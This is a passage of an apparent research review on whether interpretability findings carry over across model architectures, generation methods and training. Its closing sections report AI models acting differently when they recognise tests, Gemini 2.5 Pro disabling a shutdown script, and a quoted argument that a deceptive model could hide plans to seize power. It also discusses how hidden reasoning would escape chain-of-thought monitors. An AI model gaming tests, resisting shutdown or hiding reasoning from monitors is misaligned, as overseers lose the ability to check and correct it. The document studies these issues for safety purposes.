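The recurrent layers just before the attention layer do this, which is why copying their output between prompts redirected Qwen3.5-9B's answer in 97 to 99 percent of cases across three prompt wordings. To find out what this output changes, Zeng and colleagues recalculated the attention weights, omitting it from either the query or the keys. Normally, the attention layer gives the right dictionary entry about 230 times as much weight as a typical wrong one. Without the recurrent output in the query, the ratio fell to about 4, and the right entry got the most weight in only about half of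 the prompts. Without it in the keys, the ratio was still about 120. The recurrent layers therefore mainly build the query.

The block's recurrent state contains which entry to look up. Copying this state just before the final token redirected 99 percent of answers, while copying the vector that enters the block at the final token redirected none.

The first recurrent block has a simpler role in this task: preserving each token's identity. Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately, and the model still answered every question correctly. But the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so the block also does things this task does not reveal.

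### Moving a recurrent block from one model to another

Two companies independently trained Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite, which uses Mamba-2. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the recurrent block that builds the query in one model could do the same job in the other. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations and left both models' weights unchanged.

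Some of the restored accuracy could come from the linear maps or from the feed-forward parts moved with the block. The researchers therefore tested a linear map alone, and the transplanted block with its recurrent part switched off. The table shows retrieval accuracy in the receiving model.

| Block moved from → to | Own block removed | Linear map only | New block, recurrence off | New block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
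| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite-1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite-7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The first three swaps restore most of the lost accuracy, and the controls show that the recurrent computation is responsible. This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a similarity score, because a part of one model still works when placed inside another.

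The last swap mostly failed. Zeng and colleagues evaluated Qwen3.5-9B after its first retrieving attention layer, where the intact model scores 0.75, so that later layers could not compensate. Granite-7B divides the work between two recurrent blocks separated by an attention layer. They had to run these blocks one after the other without that layer, which may explain the result.

The success of the other swaps is also limited in scope. Both models are hybrids in which the block prepares a query for an attention layer. The experiment shows that one kind of recurrence can replace another in this role. It does not show that a recurrent block could replace attention, or that the swap would work for anything more complicated than looking up a word in a list.

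Model size can matter as much as the type of recurrence. In Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, a single recurrent block guides all the main attention layers that retrieve the answer. In the two larger models, no single block can redirect the answer. Zeng and colleagues had to transplant five blocks together to redirect 98 percent of answers in the 27-billion-parameter model, which has the same design as the 9-billion-parameter one, and three to redirect 75 percent in the 35-billion-parameter model.

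### A key that the question does not mention

A harder version of retrieval requires two steps. Suppose Alice owns the ball in a story, and a separate line places her in the garden. A model asked for the ball's location must first identify Alice as its owner and then look up where she is. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) followed this intermediate result through twelve models, including ordinary transformers and several kinds of hybrid.

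One experiment copied the residual stream at the final token from one story into another. The 14th line of the first story says that Alice is in the office. In the second story, Alice is in the garden, and the 14th line says that Bob is in the kitchen. If the copy makes "office" more likely, that would show the vector contained the answer itself, whereas "kitchen" would show it contained the position of the line to look up.

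| Content of the copied vector | Answer that becomes more likely |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The key, Alice | Garden |
| The position of the fact, line 14 | Kitchen |

The second story also puts Carol in the hall, which none of the three possibilities predicts. Subtracting the change in its logit removes effects that raise or lower all the answers together, so the strength of the key is

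κ = Δlogit(garden) − Δlogit(hall)

The researchers copied the vector at every depth. In all twelve models, κ peaked just before the layer that contributed most to turning the key into an answer, and fell across that layer. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, for example, κ grew until layer 40, an attention layer, then fell sharply as the finished answer replaced the key. Attention accounted for 95 percent of the conversion from key to answer, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention.

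Ordinary transformers followed the same order, first the key and then the lookup, but spread the conversion over more layers. They used the equivalent of 2.9 to 8.0 equally important attention layers, while hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers used 1.7 to 2.0. In the hybrids, recurrent layers carried the key to the attention layer that used it. Zeng and colleagues found the same roles for the two kinds of layer using a different task and a different intervention, which makes the finding more credible than either study would alone.

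Within the main attention layer, copying the changes in just eight heads reproduced nearly all of κ in Nemotron-H and about 70 percent of it in a Granite hybrid. This fits Michalak and Abreu's finding that hybrids need only a small share of their heads for retrieval.

But Kale and colleagues also found retrieval in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. Their hybrids have between two and eight of these layers. They replaced the layers' memory with one from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places, and compared the result with a memory from a matching story without the swap. In Nemotron-H, the swap multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7. The effect appeared in four of seven hybrids, with factors from 1.3 to 2.7. When they also changed the order of the facts, the answer followed Alice's name rather than the line number, so these layers were looking up the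 name in their memory.

The swap had a weak effect, changing the odds but not the top answer, because the last attention layer had already given its own answer a large lead. With that layer's contribution at the final token removed, the swap made its own location the top answer in 22 percentage points more stories in Nemotron-H, and in 1.4 to 11 points more in the other three models.

These results partly reconcile the studies of hybrids. RecurrentGemma-9B, one of the models Michalak and Abreu tested, showed no such effect. Its recurrent state is a vector that the model updates entry by entry, with no key-value pairs for a query to search. Michalak and Abreu's conclusion may therefore be nearly right for RecurrentGemma-9B but wrong for Nemotron-H.

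Architecture doesn't fully determine the mechanism either. NVIDIA made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by pruning a 12-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. The smaller model retrieves from its later recurrent memory, but the larger one does not, even though both use Mamba-2 layers.

### Retrieval by position or by content

Models can also differ in what they use to find an answer. Suppose a text lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the box with the hat. Enouen and Galhotra distinguish three mechanisms. If the hat is third in the list, a positional mechanism represents that position and then fetches the third box. A lexical mechanism searches for the box linked to the word "hat", much as induction does. A reflexive mechanism carries a pointer directly to the answer. Enouen and Galhotra group the lexical and reflexive mechanisms as retrieval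 by content.

They patched activations between pairs of prompts in which each mechanism would produce a different answer, and calculated

*r* = positional cases / (lexical cases + reflexive cases)

Of 22 transformers tested on 29 retrieval tasks, thirteen apply the positional encoding RoPE the same way in every layer and nine vary it between layers. The first group had ratios from 0.59 to 1.85 and the second from 0.28 to 0.53. These ranges do not overlap, but the gap between them is small. The models also differ in size, training data and other design choices, any of which could contribute to the difference.

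To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra examined three versions of a 665-million-parameter model that other researchers had trained with the same settings.

| Version | *r* after training on 16K-token texts | *r* after further training on 32K-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer, all attention global | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| RoPE in every layer, half the layers local | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| RoPE only in the local layers | 0.14 | 0.13 |

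The drop from 0.30 to 0.14 combines the effects of two changes, adding local attention and removing RoPE from the global layers. Local attention alone did not lower the ratio. The effect of removing RoPE is the drop from 0.40 to 0.14, or from 0.27 to 0.13 after further training. All three versions retrieved mostly by content on this task, so removing RoPE changed the balance between mechanisms that every version had.

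Probe results suggest that the last version relies more on content because it represents order less clearly. At each box in the list, a probe could identify the box's position with 94.8 percent accuracy in the first version and 82.7 percent in the last, while accuracy for the object in the box stayed at about 99 percent.

The shift also helps explain where the models fail. When a question asked for several values linked to one key in a long text, the version with RoPE only in its local layers scored 80.8 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for the version with RoPE everywhere. But retrieval by content makes similar keys easier to confuse. When the text contained four competing keys that shared two of their four words, the version with RoPE only in its local layers scored 57.4 percent, and the version with RoPE everywhere scored 84.6 percent.

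Enouen and Galhotra also looked briefly at three hybrids with recurrent layers. Qwen3.5-4B had a ratio of 0.72, well within the range of ordinary RoPE transformers, although three quarters of its layers are recurrent. RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H-1B had ratios of about 0.6, but nearly half of their answers fitted none of the three mechanisms. These two models may retrieve in a way that researchers have not yet described. Their small size could also explain the result, since 43 percent of answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small transformer, also fitted none of the three.

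At least by this measure, therefore, a change that leaves a model a transformer can alter its retrieval mechanism more than adding recurrent layers does. The name of an architecture is a poor guide to how well a finding about retrieval will transfer.

### Task, algorithm or components?

Whether two models retrieve an answer in the same way depends on the level of description. At the task level, they match if both answer 3 after the final C, but this doesn't show where to intervene. At the algorithm level, they match if both link C to 3, store the link, and use the final C to find it. At the component level, they match only if the same kinds of parts carry out each step at corresponding places.

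The algorithm transfers best. Transformers and Mamba both use it, as do hybrids, in which recurrent layers carry the key. Knowing the algorithm has also saved work. Arora and colleagues knew that induction needs a step that links key and value, and they had seen a convolution do this in Based, so they knew which part of Mamba to patch next. Otherwise, they might have stopped at "direct retrieval" as the explanation.

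Induction could be defined too broadly to distinguish one mechanism from another. Arora and colleagues count Mamba's mechanism as induction because it has two stages, even though Mamba stores the link between key and value at a token that belongs to the next pair. Almost any model that retrieves a value by its key must connect the two somehow and use the connection later. If induction meant only that, finding it in a new architecture would be no more informative than finding that the architecture can do the task.

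However, the claim still has content if it excludes some alternatives. One is retrieval by position, in which a model could fetch the third value without ever linking it to its key. Kale et al. and Enouen and Galhotra both designed prompts for which retrieval by position would give a different answer, and both found models that use position to some degree. The algorithm also yields specific predictions, for example that disabling whatever links neighbouring tokens should prevent retrieval. This prediction was right for Mamba on adjacent pairs, but it had to be amended for the grammar task because another part of the model could take over.

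Knowledge of components transfers least. Across architectures, the link moves from an attention head to a convolution, from the value to the next token, and from two layers to one. Zeng and colleagues provide the best counterexample by exchanging blocks between Qwen and Granite, but they first had to find the right block in each model. Knowing the algorithm narrows the search for someone who wants to monitor or edit retrieval in a new model, but locating the parts still takes new experiments, sometimes even for a larger model of the same design.

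## What survives a change in how models generate text or are trained?

The language models compared so far generate text from left to right and were trained to predict the next token. Developers can change how a model generates text or is trained while keeping the same kinds of layers. Diffusion language models fill in a text over several passes. Looped models run some of their layers repeatedly before generating each token. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, which changes its weights but not its architecture.

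### One denoising step

Many diffusion language models mark missing tokens with a placeholder called a mask, written □ here. Suppose the text is "The □ Tower is in □". The model attends to the whole text, both forwards and backwards, and computes probabilities for the token at each masked position. It fills every masked position with a prediction, then masks some of these predictions again, for example the least certain ones. If it keeps "Eiffel" and masks the last word again, the next step starts from "The Eiffel Tower is in □", where "Paris" is much easier to predict.

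During training, the developer masks a random share *t* of the tokens in a real text and minimises

loss = (1/*t*) × sum over masked positions of −log *p*(right token | partly masked text)

A diffusion language model is usually still a transformer with a residual stream, so researchers can record and change its activations as before. But they have to decide at which positions and denoising steps to do so.

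### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at six depths in each of two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and two ordinary models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features. For the diffusion models, they trained one set of autoencoders on activations at masked positions and another on those at visible tokens.

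In early layers of the diffusion models, replacing activations with reconstructions from some very sparse autoencoders slightly improved predictions. This improvement does not show that the reconstructions were accurate, because a perfect reconstruction would leave the predictions unchanged.

Many of the features had recognisable meanings. A judge model read a written description of a feature and predicted which new passages would activate it. It was right every time for a feature that responds to the letters "ht", 93 percent of the time for one about the Internet of Things, and only 29 percent of the time for one that responds to the letter "e".

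To steer a diffusion model, the researchers added a feature's direction to the residual stream at each of 30 denoising steps. They scored the result as

*S* = *C* + 0.3*P*

where *C* is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the concept and *P* is the relative drop in perplexity, which is negative if the text becomes less fluent. The comparison between Qwen and Dream is the most informative part, since Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5-7B.

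| Layer | Qwen | Dream, autoencoder trained on visible tokens | Dream, autoencoder trained on masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues say that diffusion models typically have a two- to tenfold steering advantage in deep layers. At layer 23, though, the better Dream result is only 1.6 times Qwen's, and at layer 27 the ratio is meaningless because Qwen's score is negative. The researchers also steered every position in Dream 30 times, but steered Qwen in a single left-to-right pass. The experiment therefore shows that steering works in diffusion models, but not that their features are better suited to it.

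Some developers see diffusion as an advantage for interpretability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that routes every prediction through explicit concepts. Its developers chose a diffusion objective partly because, when someone switches on a concept, a model that writes in any order can determine where in the text to express it.

### Induction around a mask

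A diffusion model can face the earlier retrieval task with the missing number in the middle:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C □ F

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small diffusion transformers and ordinary counterparts that differed only in training objective and attention direction. The models had one to three attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Both kinds learned induction abruptly, and both needed at least two layers to learn it.

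In the diffusion models, one head in the first layer copies the previous token into each position, and another copies the next token. The vectors at 3 and at the mask then both contain the information that C comes before and F comes after. Heads in the second layer match the two vectors on this information and copy 3 to the mask. This works equally well if the complete sequence comes after the mask.

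An ordinary transformer needs such a record only at 3, because it predicts at the final C, where that token is visible. The known account of induction therefore gives the right two-step outline but omits the next-token head and the record at the mask.

Catruna and Radoi confirmed the two routes by giving the model conflicting evidence. In terms of the example, the input contained "C 3 Q", which matches only on the left, and "J 8 F", which matches only on the right. The model assigned 3 and 8 about equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted its prediction towards 8, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards 3.

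Seeing both sides also explains why the diffusion models do better at this task. When two-layer diffusion models could see only the left neighbours, repeating the sequence multiplied the probability of the correct token by about 9, compared with 32 in the ordinary models. When they could see both sides, the factor was about 81.

The diffusion models also track what share of the text is masked, which an ordinary model doesn't need to do. The input doesn't give this share directly, but a linear probe could read it from a single position after the first attention layer. Patching along the probe's direction changed how uncertain the predictions were, so the linear representation hypothesis held for this quantity.

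### Turning an ordinary model into a diffusion model

Developers often make diffusion language models by retraining autoregressive ones, so researchers can compare a model before and after the change. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two autoregressive models with their diffusion versions: Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and Llama 2 7B with DiffuLLaMA.

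Two of the four tasks depend only on earlier text. In the first, the model completes a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with the right name, and in the second, it names a year later than a given one. The remaining two require the model to consider the whole sequence. In Countdown, it combines given numbers to reach a target, and in the last task, it fills a gap between two passages.

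For each model and task, the researchers estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the answer and kept the 1,000 strongest. The table shows roughly how many of these connections the two versions share, calculated from the researchers' overlap scores, and the average layer of the important computation, weighted by contribution.

| Task | Shared connections, Qwen and Dream | Shared connections, Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer, Qwen → Dream | Average layer, Llama 2 → DiffuLLaMA |
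|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the name | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves mechanisms for tasks that depend on earlier text and reorganises them for tasks that depend on the whole text. Computation moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier on the last two tasks in both pairs of models, which supports this conclusion well. The shared connections support it less well, because Qwen and Dream share more of them for filling a gap than for choosing a name.

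The connections that survived matter for the naming task. Removing these shared connections reduced accuracy to 28.1 percent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen connections that were not shared left it at 92.4 percent.

The comparison covers only examples that both versions solved, which for Countdown is about a fifth of the puzzles. Retraining changed the data as well as the objective, so the objective may not explain every difference. Because each pair started with the same weights, some overlap is inherited, and a diffusion model trained from scratch might share less.

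Important components in the diffusion versions were also less specialised. Dream, for instance, spread information about names across many components, whereas single attention heads in Qwen pointed clearly to particular names. A researcher looking for one decisive head in Dream could miss most of the mechanism.

These studies tested methods and mechanisms most thoroughly. They found describable features in diffusion models, but did not match them individually with features of ordinary models. They also did not try to reuse a trained artefact after the change. The closest test was between two versions of the diffusion model Dream. Autoencoders trained on the base version worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on that version, except at the deepest of the six layers tested. Since Dream was developed from Qwen, trying Qwen's autoencoders in Dream would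 be a natural next experiment.

### DiffusionGemma and the written record

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can check this text for signs of deception or misuse. Such monitoring reads outputs rather than activations, so it is not one of the five kinds of interpretability knowledge, but safety work relies on it heavily. It is imperfect because the written steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Still, an ordinary model can do only limited computation before it must write the next token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

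Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied whether this remains true of Google DeepMind's diffusion version of Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens, starting from random tokens instead of masks. From one denoising step to the next, it passes on its current tokens and, for each position, a vector that averages the token vectors by their probability. A position that is 70 percent "Paris" and 30 percent "Rome" would thus have the vector

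*s* = 0.7 × *e*(Paris) + 0.3 × *e*(Rome)

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation that passes through nothing people can read. Over 48 steps, the model's depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if these vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

To find out which is right, Engels and colleagues removed the information about every token with a probability below 3 percent, and the model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the first steps, more than 85 percent of the remaining tokens matched, or closely resembled, a token at or near the same position in the finished text. The vectors therefore mostly contain readable guesses. Monitors that read only the finished responses did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4.

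But the finished text may not show how the model reached its answer. When DiffusionGemma was asked to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then explain, it first predicted 9, then filled in the explanation, and then changed the answer to 8. In another task, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to compute later numbers, and then replaced it. A monitor can see these steps only if the developer saves the intermediate tokens.

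The good result also depends on DiffusionGemma's design. Its vectors are readable largely because they are averages of token vectors, and it writes longer responses as several blocks in order. Researchers would not have this help with a model that passed on arbitrary vectors.

### One pass through a loop

Looped models do pass on such vectors. In the earlier story, Alice owns the ball and is in the garden. A model asked where the ball is could write "The ball is Alice's" and then use that sentence to work out that the ball is in the garden. A looped model could instead represent Alice in its activations on one pass and look up her location on the next, without writing the intermediate sentence.

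In the simplest design, the model turns the text into vectors *h*₀ and applies the same block of layers *f* repeatedly:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ₜ)

After the last pass, it converts the vectors into a prediction. In a second design, the vectors start as random numbers, and the model supplies the encoded text *e* again on every pass:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ₜ, *e*)

A related method feeds a hidden vector, called a continuous "thought", back into the first layer as if it were the next token.

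A small network can do a lot of hidden computation this way. The looped model Huginn has only eight distinct layers, but it repeats four of them an average of 32 times during training. With 32 passes, it runs 132 layers before each token.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) examined eight looped language models after every pass through the loop. Intermediate states are simpler to decode in these models than in an ordinary transformer, because every pass ends at the same place in the network.

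In six of the eight models, 76 to 89 percent of the tokens in an answer were settled after the first pass, meaning that the most likely token never changed again. In Huginn, only a third were settled after one pass, and reaching 90 percent took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes. In most current looped models, later passes thus seem mainly to increase certainty about tokens that are already settled. But many tokens in any answer are easy to predict, and the few that change late could be the ones the reasoning depends on.

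Some findings about ordinary transformers also hold inside the loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared how widely attention spreads at each depth, and used probes and the logit lens to track how the answer develops. Ordinary transformers go through recognisable stages, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction. Looped models often repeat these stages on every pass through the loop. In looped models converted from ordinary ones, the layers before and after the loop keep the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Huginn is again the exception, as its pattern does not resemble that of any known ordinary model.

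In three of the four models Blayney and colleagues studied, each layer's output soon became almost the same from one pass to the next, so an analysis of one late pass should largely apply to the other late ones. In the fourth, Ouro-1.4B, the outputs kept drifting.

Interventions need more care. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that swapping a single layer damaged a fully looped model much more than the models compared with it. Olszowiec and colleagues found that random noise four times the size of the starting state made models that receive the text only once produce broken or unrelated output. Models that receive the text again on every pass were largely unaffected by noise fifty times as large. A steering vector added once at the start might therefore fade in models that receive the text on every pass, although a meaningful direction could behave differently from noise.

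These experiments tested interpretability methods and a broad description of how transformers work. They examined layers, attention heads and predictions rather than individual features or complete circuits, so it remains unclear whether a looped model contains, for example, the same induction mechanism as an ordinary transformer. They also did not reuse trained artefacts, such as probes or feature dictionaries. Looped models converted from ordinary ones would be a good place to try that.

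### What happens to written reasoning?

The most important loss is the written record of the model's reasoning. Monitors that read this record miss any reasoning the model never writes down, as Olszowiec and colleagues note, citing a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. A monitor can still read what a looped model writes, but the text may leave out the steps that matter.

Decoding hidden states does not yet replace reading a written chain of thought. Olszowiec and colleagues report that earlier attempts to decode Huginn gave results that varied by layer and showed no clear chain of thought. Another method estimates how a change in a hidden state affects the output, but its estimates held for only about two passes in Huginn. The evidence is somewhat better for models that use continuous thoughts. Engels and colleagues report that others have decoded intermediate steps in these models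 with the logit lens and changed behaviour in the expected way by patching them.

No leading model is publicly known to reason mainly in its activations instead of in written text. The looped models that research groups have released are small, with about 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. Engels and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most frontier systems still reason in text, and that it is an open question whether this will change. One reason to replace text is that it discards most of the information in a model's activations. But models learn to reason in language during their initial training, and moving away from that would probably take much more training.

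### The same architecture after reasoning training

Reinforcement learning can train a model to write out long reasoning without changing its architecture. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that earn a reward.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that learned to reason from 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, but the smaller model only learned to imitate R1's output.

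The researchers looked for a short description of what had changed in the feed-forward parts. At each layer, they kept the base model's feed-forward part and trained a small network *T*, called a transcoder adapter, to supply the difference:

*F*(base)(*x*) + *T*(*x*) ≈ *F*(reasoning)(*x*)

Like a sparse autoencoder, *T* has many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each of the 28 layers had 8,192 features, with an average of 0.1 to 10 active per token. All other parts, including attention, came from the reasoning model. The researchers also tested a hybrid without *T* to check how much those parts contribute.

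| Model | Tokens for which its top prediction differs from the reasoning model's |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with adapters | 9.2–13.6% |
| Hybrid with retrained feed-forward parts | 8.5% |

With adapters, the model wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50 to 90 percent of the improvement in accuracy. A sparse correction explains most of the difference, so an account of the base model's feed-forward parts would still be a good starting point for understanding the reasoning model. The study does not show the same for attention, because the model used the reasoning model's attention unchanged.

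A language model sorted a sample of the adapter features by the text that activated them. About 48 percent looked like general language features, 37 percent concerned technical subjects, and only 8.6 percent related directly to reasoning. These percentages don't measure how much each feature matters, so reasoning could account for more or less than 8.6 percent of the change.

Hu and colleagues tested what causes a model to write "Wait" and reconsider. They traced this behaviour to 5,623 features, or 2.4 percent of the total. Most of these promote words such as "wait" or "hmm", and the rest respond to formatting at the start of the conversation. Removing them cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of answers. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26 to 20 percent on the fourth. Adding only these features to the hybrid,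 which hardly ever wrote "wait", raised its rate to 8.2.

In one case, the model had correctly arrived at 70 and then wrote "Wait". The researchers found that the number 70 had no meaningful influence on that word, and they found no new features that checked the answer or expressed doubt. The new features they did find drew mainly on representations that the base model already had. A word that looks like doubt may therefore be little more than a habit, which matters to anyone who monitors a model's written reasoning.

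The experiment tested a method and one mechanism in detail, and gives indirect evidence that the reasoning model reuses existing features. It did not test whether probes, steering vectors or feature dictionaries from the base model still work in the reasoning model. The base-to-instruct result for Dream is encouraging, but instruction tuning is a milder change than extensive reinforcement learning.

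It is also only one small model that learned by imitation. Engels and colleagues warn that heavy training on final results could make hidden representations much harder to read. Even modest reasoning training changed one finding about the Ouro models. Olszowiec and colleagues measured how well each pass predicted the next token of a prompt. The base models predicted best on the third or fourth pass, but the reasoning versions mostly did best on the first or second and got worse with further passes.

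## How much safety value is lost when findings do not transfer?

Interpretability research has already been through one large change of architecture. From about 2015 to 2020, most researchers who looked inside neural networks studied convolutional networks, which search for the same small patterns at every position in an image. The field then moved to transformers that process text. That move shows which kinds of knowledge lasted, but how much safety value is lost when a finding does not transfer depends on what people wanted to use it for.

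### From image networks to language transformers

| Kind of knowledge | Examples from image networks | What happened in language transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Probes, disabling parts of a network, generating images that excite a neuron | Researchers kept probes and causal tests but mostly gave up generating inputs |
| General concepts | Features, circuits, superposition | Still central |
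| Features | Detectors for curves and fur | No counterpart |
| Mechanisms | A circuit that recognises cars by combining detectors for wheels and windows | No direct counterpart |
| Trained artefacts | Atlases of what each neuron in a particular network responds to | Unusable |

To generate an image that activates a neuron, researchers start with random noise and adjust the pixels a little at a time. This is hard to do with text because tokens can't be changed gradually, so researchers who study language models instead collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly. The idea from vision research that simple detectors feed into more abstract ones still shapes how people describe features in language models.

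The table overstates the effect of architecture because the training data changed too. Curve detectors have no counterpart in language models mainly because text has no curves. More findings should transfer from transformers to recurrent or hybrid models, which learn from the same kind of text.

The knowledge the field left behind may also have been worth little for safety. Several groups had built tools that automatically label the neurons of vision networks. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety, writes that most neurons were hard to describe simply and that the labels did not change how people make vision systems more robust or less risky.

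The concepts and the researchers had more lasting value. Chris Olah, for example, co-wrote both the 2020 paper on features and circuits in image networks and the 2021 paper that traced induction in small transformers.

### Inspecting a model before release

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* collects 19 arguments for how this research could reduce existential risk. Four routes to safety matter most here: inspecting a model before release, fixing its faults, predicting future systems and training researchers.

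Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of inspection. In the company's alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The subtraction might itself have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, if it also removed concepts related to misalignment, but Nanda's team doubts this.

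That vector would be useless in a model with different activations, but researchers can make a new one with only another pair of prompts, without using any circuit found in an earlier model. Steering vectors also worked in Mamba and RWKV, so this kind of inspection should lose very little value in a move to recurrent models.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but that steering vectors and linear probes do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. A change of architecture therefore does the most harm to the search for unforeseen problems, because that search relies on sparse autoencoders, which are expensive to retrain.

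Some inspection doesn't need tools that examine a model's internals. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read its chain of thought and found that the model was confused, because it could not both finish its assigned maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

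This approach works with any architecture as long as the model writes out its reasoning. If developers moved to models that reason in their activations, existing tools for studying model internals would become outdated just when they were needed more.

Interpretability tools might miss deception even if they transferred perfectly. Segerie quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. It might behave well while people are watching because that is generally a good way to gain influence, and form a plan to seize power only when it has the chance. An inspector who looked before that point would find no such plan, whatever the architecture.

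### Fixing faults

When asked whether interpretability research would become obsolete if transformers were replaced, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper said that this would be a problem but that he didn't worry about it much. He argued that some methods work on any model and others have close counterparts for other architectures. His example was ROME, a technique for editing facts in a model. It was designed for transformers, but its two components, causal tracing (a form of activation patching) and rank-one editing, are more general.

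Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiment supports Casper's argument, since both ingredients worked in Mamba after the researchers searched for good places to edit. The argument is strongest for inspection and repair, where researchers can apply a method afresh to each model. It doesn't show that what they learn about one model will hold for the next.

A finding can still make repairs easier if researchers can use it to decide what to look for. Earlier work found that a single direction in a language model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Researchers can find this direction in a new model and strengthen or remove it. If a future architecture had no such direction, they would lose this shortcut but could still train the model on examples of good behaviour.

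Interpretability can also guide training. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project in which every training example contained a misleading cue that the researchers could not simply remove from the data. To keep the model from learning the cue along with the task, they identified the parts of activation space that represented the unwanted concepts and removed those parts during training. The same procedure could work on a recurrent model if its concepts occupy similarly separable parts of the activations, but researchers would have to find those parts again.

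### Predicting future systems

Prediction depends on transfer more than the other routes do, because predicting a model that does not exist yet requires findings from current models to hold in it. Researchers who want to inspect or repair a model can wait until they have it and build new tools.

One hope on Nanda's list was that understanding mechanisms would reveal general principles, like the scaling laws that describe how performance improves with size. Induction heads were an example. They form abruptly during training, which shows that a model can gain an ability suddenly.

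Segerie objects that researchers could have discovered this sudden gain without interpretability, by regularly measuring the model's errors and asking it to copy random sequences. Looking inside the model only revealed that induction heads appeared at the same time. Researchers also observed grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, before they explained it. Segerie suggests reading new conference papers to find out what future systems will look like.

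He later reviewed his own essay and changed his mind about several points, but not this one, because to his knowledge interpretability still had not reliably predicted future systems. He conceded that his claim that auditing for deception with interpretability was "out of reach" had become slightly too strong. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he was surprised by probes that detected deliberately planted bad behaviour. But he maintained that the first major audits for deception had come from studying behaviour.

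The research on other architectures only partly answers Segerie. Knowledge of induction in transformers helped researchers find the corresponding step in Mamba, but did not help them foresee Mamba-2's trouble with long phonebooks. It was even further from letting them predict whether a model would deceive its users, the kind of prediction that matters most for safety. Failure to transfer would therefore remove most of the value that people hope to get from prediction, but little of the value they have obtained so far.

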